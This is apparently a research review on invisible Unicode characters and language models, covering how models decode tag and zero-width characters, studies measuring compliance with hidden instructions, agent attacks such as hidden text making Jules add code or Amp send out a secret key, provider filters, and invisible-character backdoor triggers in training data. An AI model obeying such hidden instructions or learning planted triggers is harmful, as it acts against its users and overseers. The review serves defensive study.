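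Some of these tokens represent characters that people can't normally see or type. In Mistral's models, one of the least trained tokens is a private use character, the same type that hid code in the malicious npm packages of March 2025. In GPT-2, every ASCII control character except the line break appears to be untrained, including the tab. Land and Bartolo suspect that GPT-2's training text was normalised differently from the text people later gave the model.

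The same mismatch could affect zero-width characters. If developers reuse a vocabulary with a token for the zero-width space but train on text from which Trafilatura has deleted format characters, that token will hardly ever appear in training. The model would then have learned little about how to handle a zero-width space that a user pastes into a prompt. Researchers could check this for any model with public weights using Land and Bartolo's published tool.

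The tool can't check fragments such as F3A081 in the same way, because an incomplete character can't go into a test prompt as ordinary text. Land and Bartolo list such tokens separately, so their confirmed results don't cover Command R's tokens for incomplete tag characters.

### Why some models can read tag characters

In January 2024, Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT could follow an instruction written in tag characters. The pasted text looked harmless, but it made ChatGPT create an image. The three main explanations for this ability lead to different predictions.

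| Explanation | The model should succeed if | The model should fail if |
|---|---|---|
| It saw tag characters in training | Its corpus contained enough text in them | Cleaning removed that text |
| Their bytes follow the pattern of ASCII | Letters in other ranges follow the same pattern, even if nobody writes in them | The pattern changes |
| It decodes them with a program | It can run code | It has no code tool |

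The security researcher Johann Rehberger favours the first explanation in *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red. He wrote that the training data apparently contained such characters, but gave no evidence. Flags alone can't have taught a model to read full sentences, because the flags of England, Scotland and Wales use only nine different letters between them, all lower case, and no spaces.

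Training data may also contain demonstrations and tables of Unicode characters. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, for example, links to a file that spells "LANGUAGE LOG" in tag characters and lists each one's code point and official name. A model could learn from such a page how tag characters map to ordinary ones even if cleaning had deleted every tag character, because names like "TAG LATIN CAPITAL LETTER L" are visible text. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with tag characters in its corpus and one without, but no such experiment appears to have been published.

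The bytes themselves offer another route. A reader's comment on the Language Log post lists the bytes of the linked file as decimal numbers. They follow a simple pattern:

| Character | ASCII number | Bytes of the tag version | Last byte minus ASCII number |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 76 | 243, 160, 129, 140 | 64 |
| a | 97 | 243, 160, 129, 161 | 64 |
| Space | 32 | 243, 160, 128, 160 | 128 |

All letters have the same first three bytes, and the last byte is 64 higher than the byte for the ordinary letter. A model that ignores the repeated bytes is left with a Caesar cipher, in which every letter is shifted by the same amount. According to *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025), most leading models can read such ciphers at common shifts and can work out the shift from a short sentence.

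However, the model can't simply subtract 64, because its input is tokens, and the token for byte 140 doesn't indicate that 140 is 64 more than 76. The model has to learn the connection from other text, perhaps from fullwidth or mathematical letters, whose last bytes also generally rise by one from each letter to the next. If the tokeniser has merged some tag characters into single tokens, the pattern disappears for those characters.

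Erziev (2025), in *À la recherche du sens perdu*, tested whether models can read such patterns in general. Each of the 4,342 encodings moved every ASCII character up by a fixed multiple of 256 code points. One turns English into tag characters, another into Byzantine musical symbols, and many others into code points with no assigned character. Erziev wrote the instruction "say abracadabra" in each encoding and sent it to models with and without the plain English hint "decipher". A few models received only some of the encodings because of cost and usage limits.

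| Model | Encodings tested | Understood without the hint | Understood with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,342 | 301 | 1,299 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4,342 | 90 | 449 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4,342 | 24 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 1,416 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4,342 | 3 | 15 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 4,342 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody writes English in Byzantine musical symbols or unassigned code points, so the models can't have learned most of these encodings from examples. This is good evidence that a model can read a range without having seen it used as an alphabet. But regular bytes are evidently not enough, because all the encodings place the letters regularly and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 93% of them without the hint. Two models from the same company also differed widely. Without the hint, only 65 encodings were readable to both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

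In a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Erziev then moved each letter's number from the end of the character's bytes to near the start. Only 0.9% of the resulting two- and three-byte encodings worked, compared with 8.3% of the original three-byte encodings without the hint. The position of the letter's number seems to matter, as the byte explanation predicts.

The test was fairly easy to pass because it used only one phrase and accepted any word within three single-letter changes of "abracadabra". That word has such a distinctive pattern of repeated letters that a model might recognise it without decoding every letter. But Erziev tried each version only once, so a second attempt might have found more readable encodings. Erziev calls the explanation based on tokenisation "pure speculation", partly because the companies behind some of the best-performing models keep their tokenisers secret.

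Older models had trouble even with letters that people do use. *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension* (2024) reports that Llama-2-70B consistently failed to understand the question "Can you understand me" when it was written in various decorative alphabets. It mistook one version for a question about linear algebra. Mixtral, another open model, answered a version in bold Gothic letters with a list of countries. These letters have regular code points and appear on ordinary web pages, so the ability to read them seems to depend on the model as well as on the characters.

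Code tools are the best-documented explanation for recent models. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models questions containing hidden instructions and let them run Python in some trials. When models with this tool followed the hidden instructions, their responses typically contained a program that subtracted E0000 from each code point. Without tools or hints about the encoding, models almost never followed the instructions. But tools can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4 followed them in 16.9% of its trials without tools, most of which included a hint.

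Graves also hid instructions in strings of zero-width spaces and non-joiners that stood for zeros and ones. Each hidden letter took eight characters, so no byte corresponded to a letter. GPT-5.2 decoded these strings with tools but almost never decoded tag characters, while Claude Opus 4 did better with tag characters. Graves suggests that the tokenisers or training data differ, but didn't examine the vocabularies.

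Tokenisation may still matter even when a model has a code tool. The hidden text was in the prompt, so a model presumably had to copy the characters into its program before it could decode them. Land and Bartolo's tests show that models often can't repeat under-trained tokens. A model might therefore use the right formula and still fail because it copied the characters wrongly.

The three explanations are compatible. A model might recognise tag characters because it has read about them, decode short words from the byte pattern, and write a program for longer messages. Finding out which apply would require testing the same model with and without tools, on tag characters and on an unused Unicode range with the same byte pattern. If the model did clearly better on tag characters, that would suggest its training text had taught it something specific about them.

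### Memorising the marked text

Liu and colleagues examined a different effect of invisible characters: whether they stop a model from memorising the text around them. They designed ExpShield for people who publish text online and want to reduce the risk that a model will later reproduce it. One version splits words with invisible characters. (The others insert ordinary words and hide them with page styling.)

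The method rests on the idea that models memorise a passage mainly through its least predictable tokens. To test this, Liu and colleagues removed 40% of the tokens from passages before training. They measured how well an attacker could tell whether a passage had been in the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.56 when they removed the least predictable tokens and 0.68 when they removed the same number at random.

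ExpShield therefore uses GPT-2 to find the least predictable tokens and splits those. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on datasets with about a tenth of the examples protected this way. The table gives the score of the most successful of four attacks. An insertion budget of 0.4 allows changes equal to 40% of the original token count.

| Model and text | No protection | Budget of 0.4 | Budget of 1 |
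|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, medical text | 0.888 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| OPT-350M, Enron emails | 0.997 | 0.892 | 0.684 |
| Llama2-7B, medical text | 0.986 | 0.753 | 0.630 |

The protection worked on models other than GPT-2, probably because a word that one tokeniser splits into odd pieces is often split oddly by others too. But it required many insertions, and with the smaller budget an attacker could still identify most of the Enron emails.

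The models learned to predict the marked passages with the invisible characters in them, but this helped little with the clean text. In a test with protection on 80% of the examples, the average training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, fell to 2.35, compared with 3.56 without protection. The loss on the original, unmarked versions of the protected passages fell only from 4.22 before training to 4.02. The attack scores also come from clean text, so someone who knew the exact marks might be able to recover more. Liu and colleagues suggest using the marks to prove that a model trained on a document, which is close to the cue-and-reply method of Li and colleagues.

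Liu and colleagues acknowledge that removing the invisible characters before training defeats this version of ExpShield, but they expect that most developers won't bother because checking every token in a huge corpus takes effort. That expectation is doubtful for web corpora, since Trafilatura already deletes format characters by default. The experiments also used fine-tuning on small collections, where each passage makes up a much larger share of the training data than it would among the trillions of tokens in pretraining.

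### Cleaning the training data or the input

If cleaning removes unusual characters from a corpus, a model trained on that corpus has no exposure to them. Mady and colleagues measured this effect in a detector of AI-written text. They trained it partly on RAID, a benchmark that contains each article in its original form and in versions altered to fool detectors. Some alterations insert zero-width spaces or lookalike letters.

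Their normalisation replaces known lookalikes, standardises punctuation, removes accents, deletes every format character and collapses repeated spaces. When they applied it to a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, many altered versions became identical to the originals. Removing the duplicates left 1,223 texts and eliminated 35.4% of the sample, including every example with zero-width spaces or lookalike letters.

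Mady and colleagues trained detectors on raw and on normalised text, then tested each with and without normalising the input. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that the detectors caught when they wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts.

| Training text | Raw input | Normalised input |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | 79.5% | 94.5% |
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |

A detector trained on clean text and then given raw input did worst, catching only 11.1% of the AI-written texts with lookalike letters and 1.1% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these figures to 85.8% and 73.8%. Normalising the input as well raised both to 97.0%, the same as for unaltered text. The other ten types of alteration made little difference to the comparison.

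The evidence for normalising the input is strong. The gain is large, and its cause is obvious because normalising removes the alterations before the text reaches the detector. There is weaker evidence that training on raw text is better even when the input is normalised. The advantage was only 2.1 percentage points, and Mady and colleagues trained each detector just once. When they repeated one configuration with three random seeds, the results varied by 10.7 points. The detectors trained on normalised text also had fewer training examples.

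A detector learns from texts labelled as human or AI, while a language model in pretraining only predicts the next token, so the figures don't apply directly to language models. But if a model's training corpus has been stripped of format characters, its prompts can still contain them. Developers could prevent this mismatch by cleaning prompts in the same way, and Land and Bartolo likewise recommend identical preprocessing for the tokeniser's training data, the model's training data and the text people later enter. In a multilingual assistant, however, this cleaning would delete the non-joiners from Persian prompts, an effect that Mady and colleagues couldn't observe because they tested only English.

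### Unusual characters in model output

Models can also generate characters that readers can't see. A zero-width space takes only one token if the vocabulary has one for it, as GPT-2's does. A tag character whose bytes aren't merged into larger tokens takes four correct tokens in a row.

If a model stops partway through a character's bytes, its output contains an incomplete character. Software that expects valid UTF-8 may fail or display a replacement symbol. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that byte-level tokenisers with fewer tokens than Unicode has characters cannot avoid this risk unless they leave some characters out. A complete zero-width space causes no such error, so it is easier to overlook.

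Unusual spaces in AI-written text could come from the training text, later training, or the program that formats the answer, though some people have taken them for a deliberate watermark. One example is the no-break space, which looks like an ordinary space but has a different code point and prevents a line break between two words. No systematic count of such spaces in model output appears to have been published. Comparing the model's raw tokens with the text on screen would show whether the model or the formatting program had added them. If the model had, a search of its training data could show whether such spaces were common there, although Trafilatura converts most of those in prose to ordinary spaces.

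## Whether models follow instructions written in invisible characters

Riley Goodside's ChatGPT demonstration in January 2024 showed that a model could follow instructions written in tag characters that its user couldn't see. Johann Rehberger then built ASCII Smuggler, a public tool that converts ordinary text into tag characters and back. The Embrace The Red post introducing it also presented a chatbot that wrote invisible text in its replies, so the characters can carry data out of a system as well as instructions into it. Rehberger later used tag characters to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft had fixed that flaw by late August 2024, according to a news report that Language Log cites. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often they succeed.

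### The design of Reverse CAPTCHA

Graves measured this in early 2026 with 30 trivia questions. Each visible question had a known correct answer and came with an invisible instruction to give a different one, so the reply showed whether the model had followed the instruction.

The instruction was written either in tag characters, with one character per letter, or in the zero-width code of zeros and ones, with eight characters per letter. The system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, gave the model one of four levels of help.

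| Hint level | What the system prompt explained | What the hidden text contained |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about hidden text | A plain request for the other answer |
| Code points | Which characters were present, and that they encoded an instruction | The same request |
| Full | The complete decoding rules | The same request |
| Full, with injection | The complete decoding rules | An order to ignore all earlier instructions and give the other answer |

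Two encodings at four levels, plus a control with no hidden text, make nine versions of each question, or 270 cases in total. Graves ran them on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running Python code. Running each combination three times would give 270 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 8,100 outputs, but some were run more or fewer times, so the total was 8,308.

A grading program counted a reply as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one. A reply did not count if the model decoded the instruction but gave both answers or refused to obey. The compliance rate therefore measures obedience and can be much lower than the share of hidden texts that a model could read.

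### Compliance with and without tools

Without tools or hints, no model complied in more than 1.1% of trials, which is one reply in a typical group of 90. With tools but no hints, compliance rates ranged from 0% to 11%. With both tools and hints, they reached 98–100% in the most susceptible combinations. The table averages each model's results over both encodings and all four hint levels.

| Model | Tools off | Tools on |
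|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

Three of the four hint levels tell the model about the hidden text, so these averages overstate the risk from someone who controls only a web page. Graves distinguishes that attacker from one who can also write part of the model's instructions, such as the description of an agent's tool. The compliance rates without hints apply to the first attacker. They are low but don't rule out occasional success, because even 90 replies with no compliance are consistent with a true rate of about 3%.

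Graves also compares the two tool settings with an odds ratio. If a model complies at rate p₁ with tools and p₀ without, this is

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

The odds ratio for Claude Sonnet 4 is (0.712 ÷ 0.288) ÷ (0.169 ÷ 0.831), or about 12. GPT-5.2 has an odds ratio of 186, although it complied less than a third as often as Sonnet when both had tools. Its ratio is so high because it almost never complied without tools, so the ratios can't be used to rank the models by risk.

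The wording of the hidden text seemed to affect models differently. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 complied less often with the order to ignore earlier instructions than with the plain request (23.9% against 32.0% for Opus, and 6.1% against 11.8% for GPT-5.2). Claude Sonnet 4 complied with the order more often (59.6% against 43.7%). Graves suggests that the forceful wording may have strengthened Sonnet's tendency to follow instructions.

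However, the two prompts in that comparison differed in hints as well as wording. The order always came with the full decoding rules, while the rate for the plain request evidently averages three hint levels, including no hint. (Weighting the plain request three times as heavily as the order closely reproduces each model's overall rate.) Sonnet could have complied in at most about 6% of its trials without hints. Excluding those trials raises its rate for the plain request to between 62% and 66%, so the forceful wording probably made Sonnet slightly less compliant too.

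### Why GPT-5.2 ignored tag characters

The choice of encoding made a large difference to some models. This table averages over all hint levels and both tool settings.

| Model | Zero-width characters | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 0.1% |

With tools and either a hint about the code points or the full rules, GPT-5.2 followed 69–70% of the plain requests written in zero-width characters but almost none of those written in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed 48–68% of the zero-width requests and all of the tag-character requests.

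Graves suggests, but did not test, that one company's tokeniser may give zero-width characters their own tokens and merge tag characters, while the other company's may do the opposite. Results from two models weaken the pattern by company. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with zero-width characters than with tag characters, and GPT-4o-mini rarely complied with either.

The length of the encoding could explain Opus's results without any difference between tokenisers. If a model copied each invisible character into its decoding program correctly 99.5% of the time (an invented figure), it would copy 12 tag characters without error in 0.995¹² = 94% of attempts, but 96 zero-width characters in only 0.995⁹⁶ = 62%. Length can't explain the results of GPT-5.2, which did far better with the longer encoding.

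GPT-5.2's rate of 0.1% for tag characters is about one reply in 720, low enough to be a coincidence. The simplest explanation for the low rate is that OpenAI deletes tag characters before they reach the model. The model would then receive only the visible question, so neither decoding rules nor Python could help it. Zero-width characters would still get through.

Rehberger reported such a filter before Reverse CAPTCHA appeared, in *Amp Code*, a 2025 Embrace The Red post about a coding agent. He wrote that OpenAI was apparently the only major company that had dealt with tag characters in the model itself or in its API, the interface through which other software uses the model. Graves tested all five models through their APIs, so a filter there would have affected the results. OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly described the filter, and the evidence for it comes from outsiders.

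Under-trained tokens, which models often can't copy, could produce a similar failure. One way to tell the explanations apart is to send a question with and without tag characters and compare the input token counts the API reports. If the counts match, something removed the characters before the count. If they differ, the characters got at least that far, and the tokeniser becomes a more plausible cause.

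### Hidden instructions in homework

A study of homework assignments found much higher compliance. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) describes a tool that lets a teacher hide an instruction in an assignment using invisible tag characters. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot and submits the reply unread, the submission may contain a telltale code. The hidden text also includes an instruction to remind the student to work independently and disclose any use of AI.

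Aiersilan and colleagues ran four assignments three times on each model, or 12 trials per model, and checked whether the code appeared in each reply. They used the companies' chat websites for Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and a hosting service for the open models. In the table, "high" means the code appeared in every trial, "low" means it appeared in 1–49% of trials, and "none" means it never appeared.

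| Model family | Tag characters reach the model, according to the study | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, 3.5 and 4 | Yes | High |
| GPT-4, 4o and 4 Turbo | Yes | High |
| GPT-5 series | No | None |
| Gemini 1.5, 2 and 3.x Pro | Yes | High |
| Grok 4 Fast | Yes | High |
| Qwen3 (235B) | Yes | High |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | Yes | None |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | Yes | Low |
| Mistral Codestral | Yes | Low |
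| Mistral Large and Medium | No | None |
| Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | No | None |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | None |

Twelve trials give only a rough estimate of how often a model complies. A model that complied every time could have a true rate as low as 78%, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05, and one that never complied could have a true rate as high as 22%. The ratings also combine the study's own trials with company announcements and earlier security reports, which matters most for the older GPT models. If OpenAI's filter covered every model, these should also have failed to follow the hidden instructions, but their "high" rating may partly reflect reports from before OpenAI introduced the filter.

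The middle column is less certain than the last one. Aiersilan and colleagues infer that OpenAI removed the characters before GPT-5 received them, and suggest that the tokenisers of Llama and the larger Mistral models lost them. That is doubtful for at least Llama 3, whose byte-level tokeniser can represent any character. A model can receive all the bytes of a hidden instruction and still be unable to read it. Qwen2.5's output doesn't show whether it failed for that reason or read the instruction without acting on it.

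### Two very different results for Claude

Both studies tested Claude 4 models. Without hints, the models almost never followed the invisible instructions in Graves's trials unless they had access to Python, while Aiersilan and colleagues rate them as complying every time. Several differences between the experiments could contribute to the disagreement.

The homework instruction was harmless and didn't conflict with the assignment, so a model could write the essay and add a code at the end. In Reverse CAPTCHA, it had to give a wrong answer to a simple question. The grading increased this difference, because a reply with both answers failed in Reverse CAPTCHA, while a full essay plus the code succeeded in the homework test.

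The homework message was also longer, and a model can work out a letter shift more easily from a sentence than from a two-word command. The chat websites may have offered tools or instructions that the bare API didn't, and the ratings for Claude also draw on earlier security reports. Nobody appears to have run the homework instruction through Claude's API with and without Python, which would separate some of these explanations.

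In Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, Rehberger reports that many models read tag characters directly, but that encodings made from only two invisible characters usually require a prompt that explains them or a tool that decodes them. Rehberger also found that attacks were more reliable when a short visible phrase before the hidden text asked the model to act on it. An attacker who controls only a web page can supply this phrase, which acts as a weak hint. The no-hint rate in Reverse CAPTCHA may therefore underestimate how often models follow hidden instructions on web pages that include such a phrase.

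BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that the security company FireTail found in 2025 that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were susceptible, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude were resistant. The test result for Claude contradicts both the homework study and several of Rehberger's demonstrations. Differences in the product, the model version or the hidden text could explain the discrepancy.

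FireTail's *Peek a Boo 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) reports a separate test of text hidden in an emoji. The method worked on Gemini and, on a second attempt, on Grok, but failed on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant. DeepSeek had been susceptible to tag characters, so a result for one encoding doesn't necessarily apply to another.

### Models tested in August 2026

The most recent known tests cover five models. On August 5, 2026, Aiersilan and colleagues sent two of the assignments three times each to Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash through their APIs. All three models followed the hidden instruction in every trial. The researchers then added visible instructions like those a student might type around a pasted assignment. The table shows how often the models still followed the hidden instruction. A few cells have fewer than six trials because of technical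 errors.

| Visible addition | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Ignore instructions injected into the pasted text | 1 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| Treat the pasted text as data | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Treat it as data and add no extra lines | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Restate the assignment, then answer the restatement in a new chat | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
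| Add no extra lines | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Telling the model not to obey the pasted text worked in 47 of 51 trials across the three versions of that instruction. Restating the assignment worked every time because the restatement contained no tag characters.

When given a visible instruction to add no extra lines and a hidden one to add a reminder and a code, the two larger models nearly always followed the hidden one. On Grok's website, the displayed reasoning mentioned the conflict before the model followed the hidden text. The smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash followed the visible instruction every time, so more capable models aren't necessarily safer against hidden instructions.

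Aiersilan and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on their chat websites. GPT-5.6 Sol's reply showed no sign of the hidden instruction, as with the earlier GPT-5 models. Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained instructions in hidden characters, summarised them and said that it had not acted on them. This shows that it could decode tag characters, but Reverse CAPTCHA's grading would have counted the reply as a failure to comply.

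Opus 5's caution may come from broader work against prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios and found no successful attacks. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These results don't isolate invisible characters, so they can't show how often Opus 5 would follow instructions written in them.

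### From a document to an agent's commands

A hidden instruction can work only if its characters reach the model intact. Aiersilan and colleagues sent a 256-byte message through common document and messaging programs, copied it out and checked every character. The message survived in Word, Google Docs, PDF text, Gmail, Outlook, Slack and three widely used course websites, but was lost in posts on X and in some versions of Apple Notes. Language Log noted in 2024 that WordPress also appeared to remove tag characters. An assistant that reads web pages through Trafilatura would not receive them either, but one that reads the raw page would.

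A hidden instruction is more dangerous when the model that follows it can run commands. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes a test in which the coding agent Jules received a GitHub issue with hidden text, then added an unwanted function to a program, compiled it and ran it. The user could see the extra function in Jules's plan, but the system approved the plan automatically. Embrace The Red also reports that, in a similar test, hidden text made the coding agent Amp search for a secret access key and send it out in a web address.

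Invisible instructions can also reach agents through skills, which are folders of instructions that agents load for particular tasks. In Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, Rehberger added invisible text to a copy of a real OpenAI skill, and a Claude-based agent ran the command in that text. The agent had permission to run commands without asking.

None of these posts reports a success rate, and Rehberger notes that invisible instructions work less reliably than visible ones. Invisible instructions also seem to be rare outside demonstrations. Rehberger scanned two public collections of skills and found only emoji and a few test files for security scanners. Similarly, Nakibly and Babo found only one invisible instruction to agents in two million READMEs.

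### What providers do about tag characters

Rehberger reported the behaviour to Google on February 22, 2024. According to Embrace The Red, Google accepted the report as a valid bug. Gemini was less capable then, and it did not frequently follow instructions written in tag characters until version 2.5, in 2025. When FireTail reported the problem again that year, Google replied that it was not a security bug. Google classed it as social engineering, meaning a way of tricking the user, and planned no fix, according to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*. The August 2026 results are consistent with Google having left the problem unfixed.

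Anthropic apparently had no plans for a general filter in 2025. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* therefore places the responsibility on companies that build products with Claude, although it says newer Claude models sometimes refused hidden instructions. On February 10, 2026, Rehberger retried the skill demonstration, and the coding agent Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused. Rehberger wasn't sure whether Anthropic had done this deliberately. A check on February 9 found no such protection for skills on the claude.ai website.

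Some application developers have fixed their own products. Amazon reported its coding assistant fixed on August 8, 2025, about a month after Rehberger disclosed the problem. Sourcegraph, which makes Amp, also fixed its agent quickly, apparently by cleaning the input. A filter in the API would protect every product that uses the model, not just one application.

*Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends removing all tag characters before text reaches the model. AWS warns that a simple filter can fail in Java, which stores each tag character as two halves. If an attacker puts a complete tag character between two loose halves, deleting it joins the halves into a new tag character. AWS's Java filter therefore also deletes loose halves and repeats the cleaning until the text stops changing. Python stores each character whole, so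 a single pass is enough.

Removing tag characters does little harm because it affects only a few flag emoji. AWS also describes a setting that blocks any message containing tag characters instead of removing them, but that could block a harmless message with an England flag in it.

Zero-width characters are harder to filter because many are legitimate, so Graves proposes removing only suspicious sequences. The filter OpenAI appears to use let through a string of 96 zero-width characters inside an English question, even though such a string is easy to recognise.

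### Whether pretraining supplies the ability

A hidden instruction works only if its characters reach the model and the model decodes the instruction and obeys it. Seeing such characters in pretraining data could directly help a model only with decoding. OpenAI appears to filter the characters out before they reach the model, and Claude Opus 5 can decode a hidden instruction and decline to follow it.

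AWS, like Rehberger in 2024, links models' ability to decode tag characters to their training data, but neither gives evidence about the characters in any corpus. The improvements in Gemini and Qwen don't show whether training data is the cause, because newer models usually have both different training data and greater general ability. No known study establishes that tag characters left in a corpus give a model this ability.

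Researchers could test whether OLMo, whose training data is public, can read tag characters without tools, and then search the data for those characters. If OLMo read them well and the data contained none, that would show that a model can learn to read tag characters without seeing them in training. If the data did contain them, researchers would still need to train a comparison model without them to find out whether they were necessary.

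Cleaning the training data may do little to stop models with code tools from following invisible instructions, because they could write a program to decode tag characters they never saw in training. Removing the characters from the prompt leaves these models with nothing to decode.

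## Whether such characters in training data can act as hidden triggers

Unlike a hidden instruction, a trigger can work even if the model can't decode it. Security researchers call the learned reaction a backdoor and the planted training examples poison. An invisible or lookalike pattern in web text could become a trigger only under four conditions:

- The pattern survives extraction and cleaning.
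- The tokeniser gives it different tokens from those of ordinary text.
- It occurs with the same behaviour often enough for the model to learn the pairing.
- It reaches the finished model again, in a prompt or in a document the model reads.

There is experimental evidence on each condition, but no known experiment has taken an invisible pattern through all four in pretraining.

### Invisible cues in fine-tuned models

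The closest test is the cue-and-reply audit by Li and colleagues. Each mark has 32 invisible characters in eight groups of four. The first five groups are the cue and the last three are the reply. A program scatters the groups between the words of a document, with most of the cue in one passage and the reply in the next. The audit uses passages that contain the cue as prompts.

An author generates K random marks, publishes documents containing one, and keeps the others for comparison. If a model never saw the documents, the published mark is no more likely than any other to produce the most replies. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1/K, or 1% with 100 marks.

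Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on sets of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles. They usually marked 40 documents in each set, but 60 when training Mistral on blog posts. The audit detected 96.7% of the marks, or 29 of 30 (five for each combination of model and text type). With so few marks, the 95% interval for the true detection rate runs from about 83% to 99.9%. The unused marks produced no replies in more than 100,000 trials, so the measured false-positive rate was zero.

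The number of marked documents made a large difference. The table shows how often a prompt produced the reply.

| Marked documents | Mistral, poems | LLaMA, poems | Mistral, news | LLaMA, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 46.4% | 46.2% | 3.9% | 67.7% |
| 40 | 87.5% | 75.3% | 29.8% | 81.5% |
| 50 | 90.3% | 81.5% | 77.2% | 89.8% |

Adding unmarked documents did not consistently weaken the effect, even when the marked share fell to 0.25%. But each poem contained its mark about ten times and the models trained on the data three times, so forty marked poems gave a model about 1,200 exposures. A larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, also learned the marks from 100 documents per mark.

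These results show that a model can learn to answer one invisible sequence with another. They don't show that the cue would work in unrelated text, because the prompts also contained the words of the marked documents, which may have helped the model recall the reply. The experiments trained only a small set of added weights, a common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Li and colleagues make no claim about pretraining, which they say may weaken such signals.

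The idea of using these characters as triggers predates today's chatbots. *BadNL* (2020) lists three zero-width characters as possible triggers. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), Li, Liu and colleagues used lookalike letters, which became "unknown" tokens, to make a fine-tuned detector miss toxic comments.

### Survival through cleaning and tokenisation

Li and colleagues also tested whether websites, file formats and cleaning software preserve 130 invisible characters. LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub preserved all 130, although many of them appeared as visible codes in the page source on LinkedIn and Reddit. PDF files preserved at most 20, depending on the font.

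The researchers then rebuilt the cleaning steps of six training corpora. The steps for C4, CCNet, RedPajama, Dolma and FineWeb removed none of the characters. The steps for the Pile removed the seven that ftfy deletes.

The result for FineWeb seems to contradict Trafilatura's code, which deletes format characters. This is probably because the test used plain-text sentences, which skipped the extraction step where Trafilatura deletes these characters. If so, a mark made of format characters on a web page would rarely reach FineWeb, but one made of variation selectors or lookalike letters could.

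Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting removed the signal from poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but preserved about two thirds of planted claims. They didn't test invisible characters, but rewriting would probably remove them too. When Li and colleagues paraphrased marked documents or translated them into another language and back, no marks survived.

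Tokenisation is a much smaller obstacle. Of the ten tokenisers in the audit study, nine kept all 130 characters and the other dropped six. GPT-4o's tokeniser used one to four extra tokens for each character. Lookalike letters also remain distinct, because they split familiar words into unusual pieces.

### Marks that models learn in pretraining

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) proposed a way for authors to prove that a model was trained on their documents. The method uses a secret random number to select which of 28 letters to replace with close lookalikes. One version makes the same replacements throughout an author's documents, while another selects them separately for each word.

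They trained small models from scratch on 100 million tokens and measured the loss, or prediction error, on the marked text. They compared it with the loss on the same text with other random replacements:

z = (loss with the real mark − average loss with unused marks) ÷ standard deviation with unused marks

A score below −2 keeps false alarms under about 5%. The word-by-word version, applied to 256 documents, was about as easy to detect as a random string of 20 characters. But when several authors marked their documents independently, the lookalike marks weakened one another. Most words have only a few lookalike spellings, so the model soon also saw the ones a given author had not used. When Li and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuned models with 50 different marks, the scores were only about −0.1 to −0.6.

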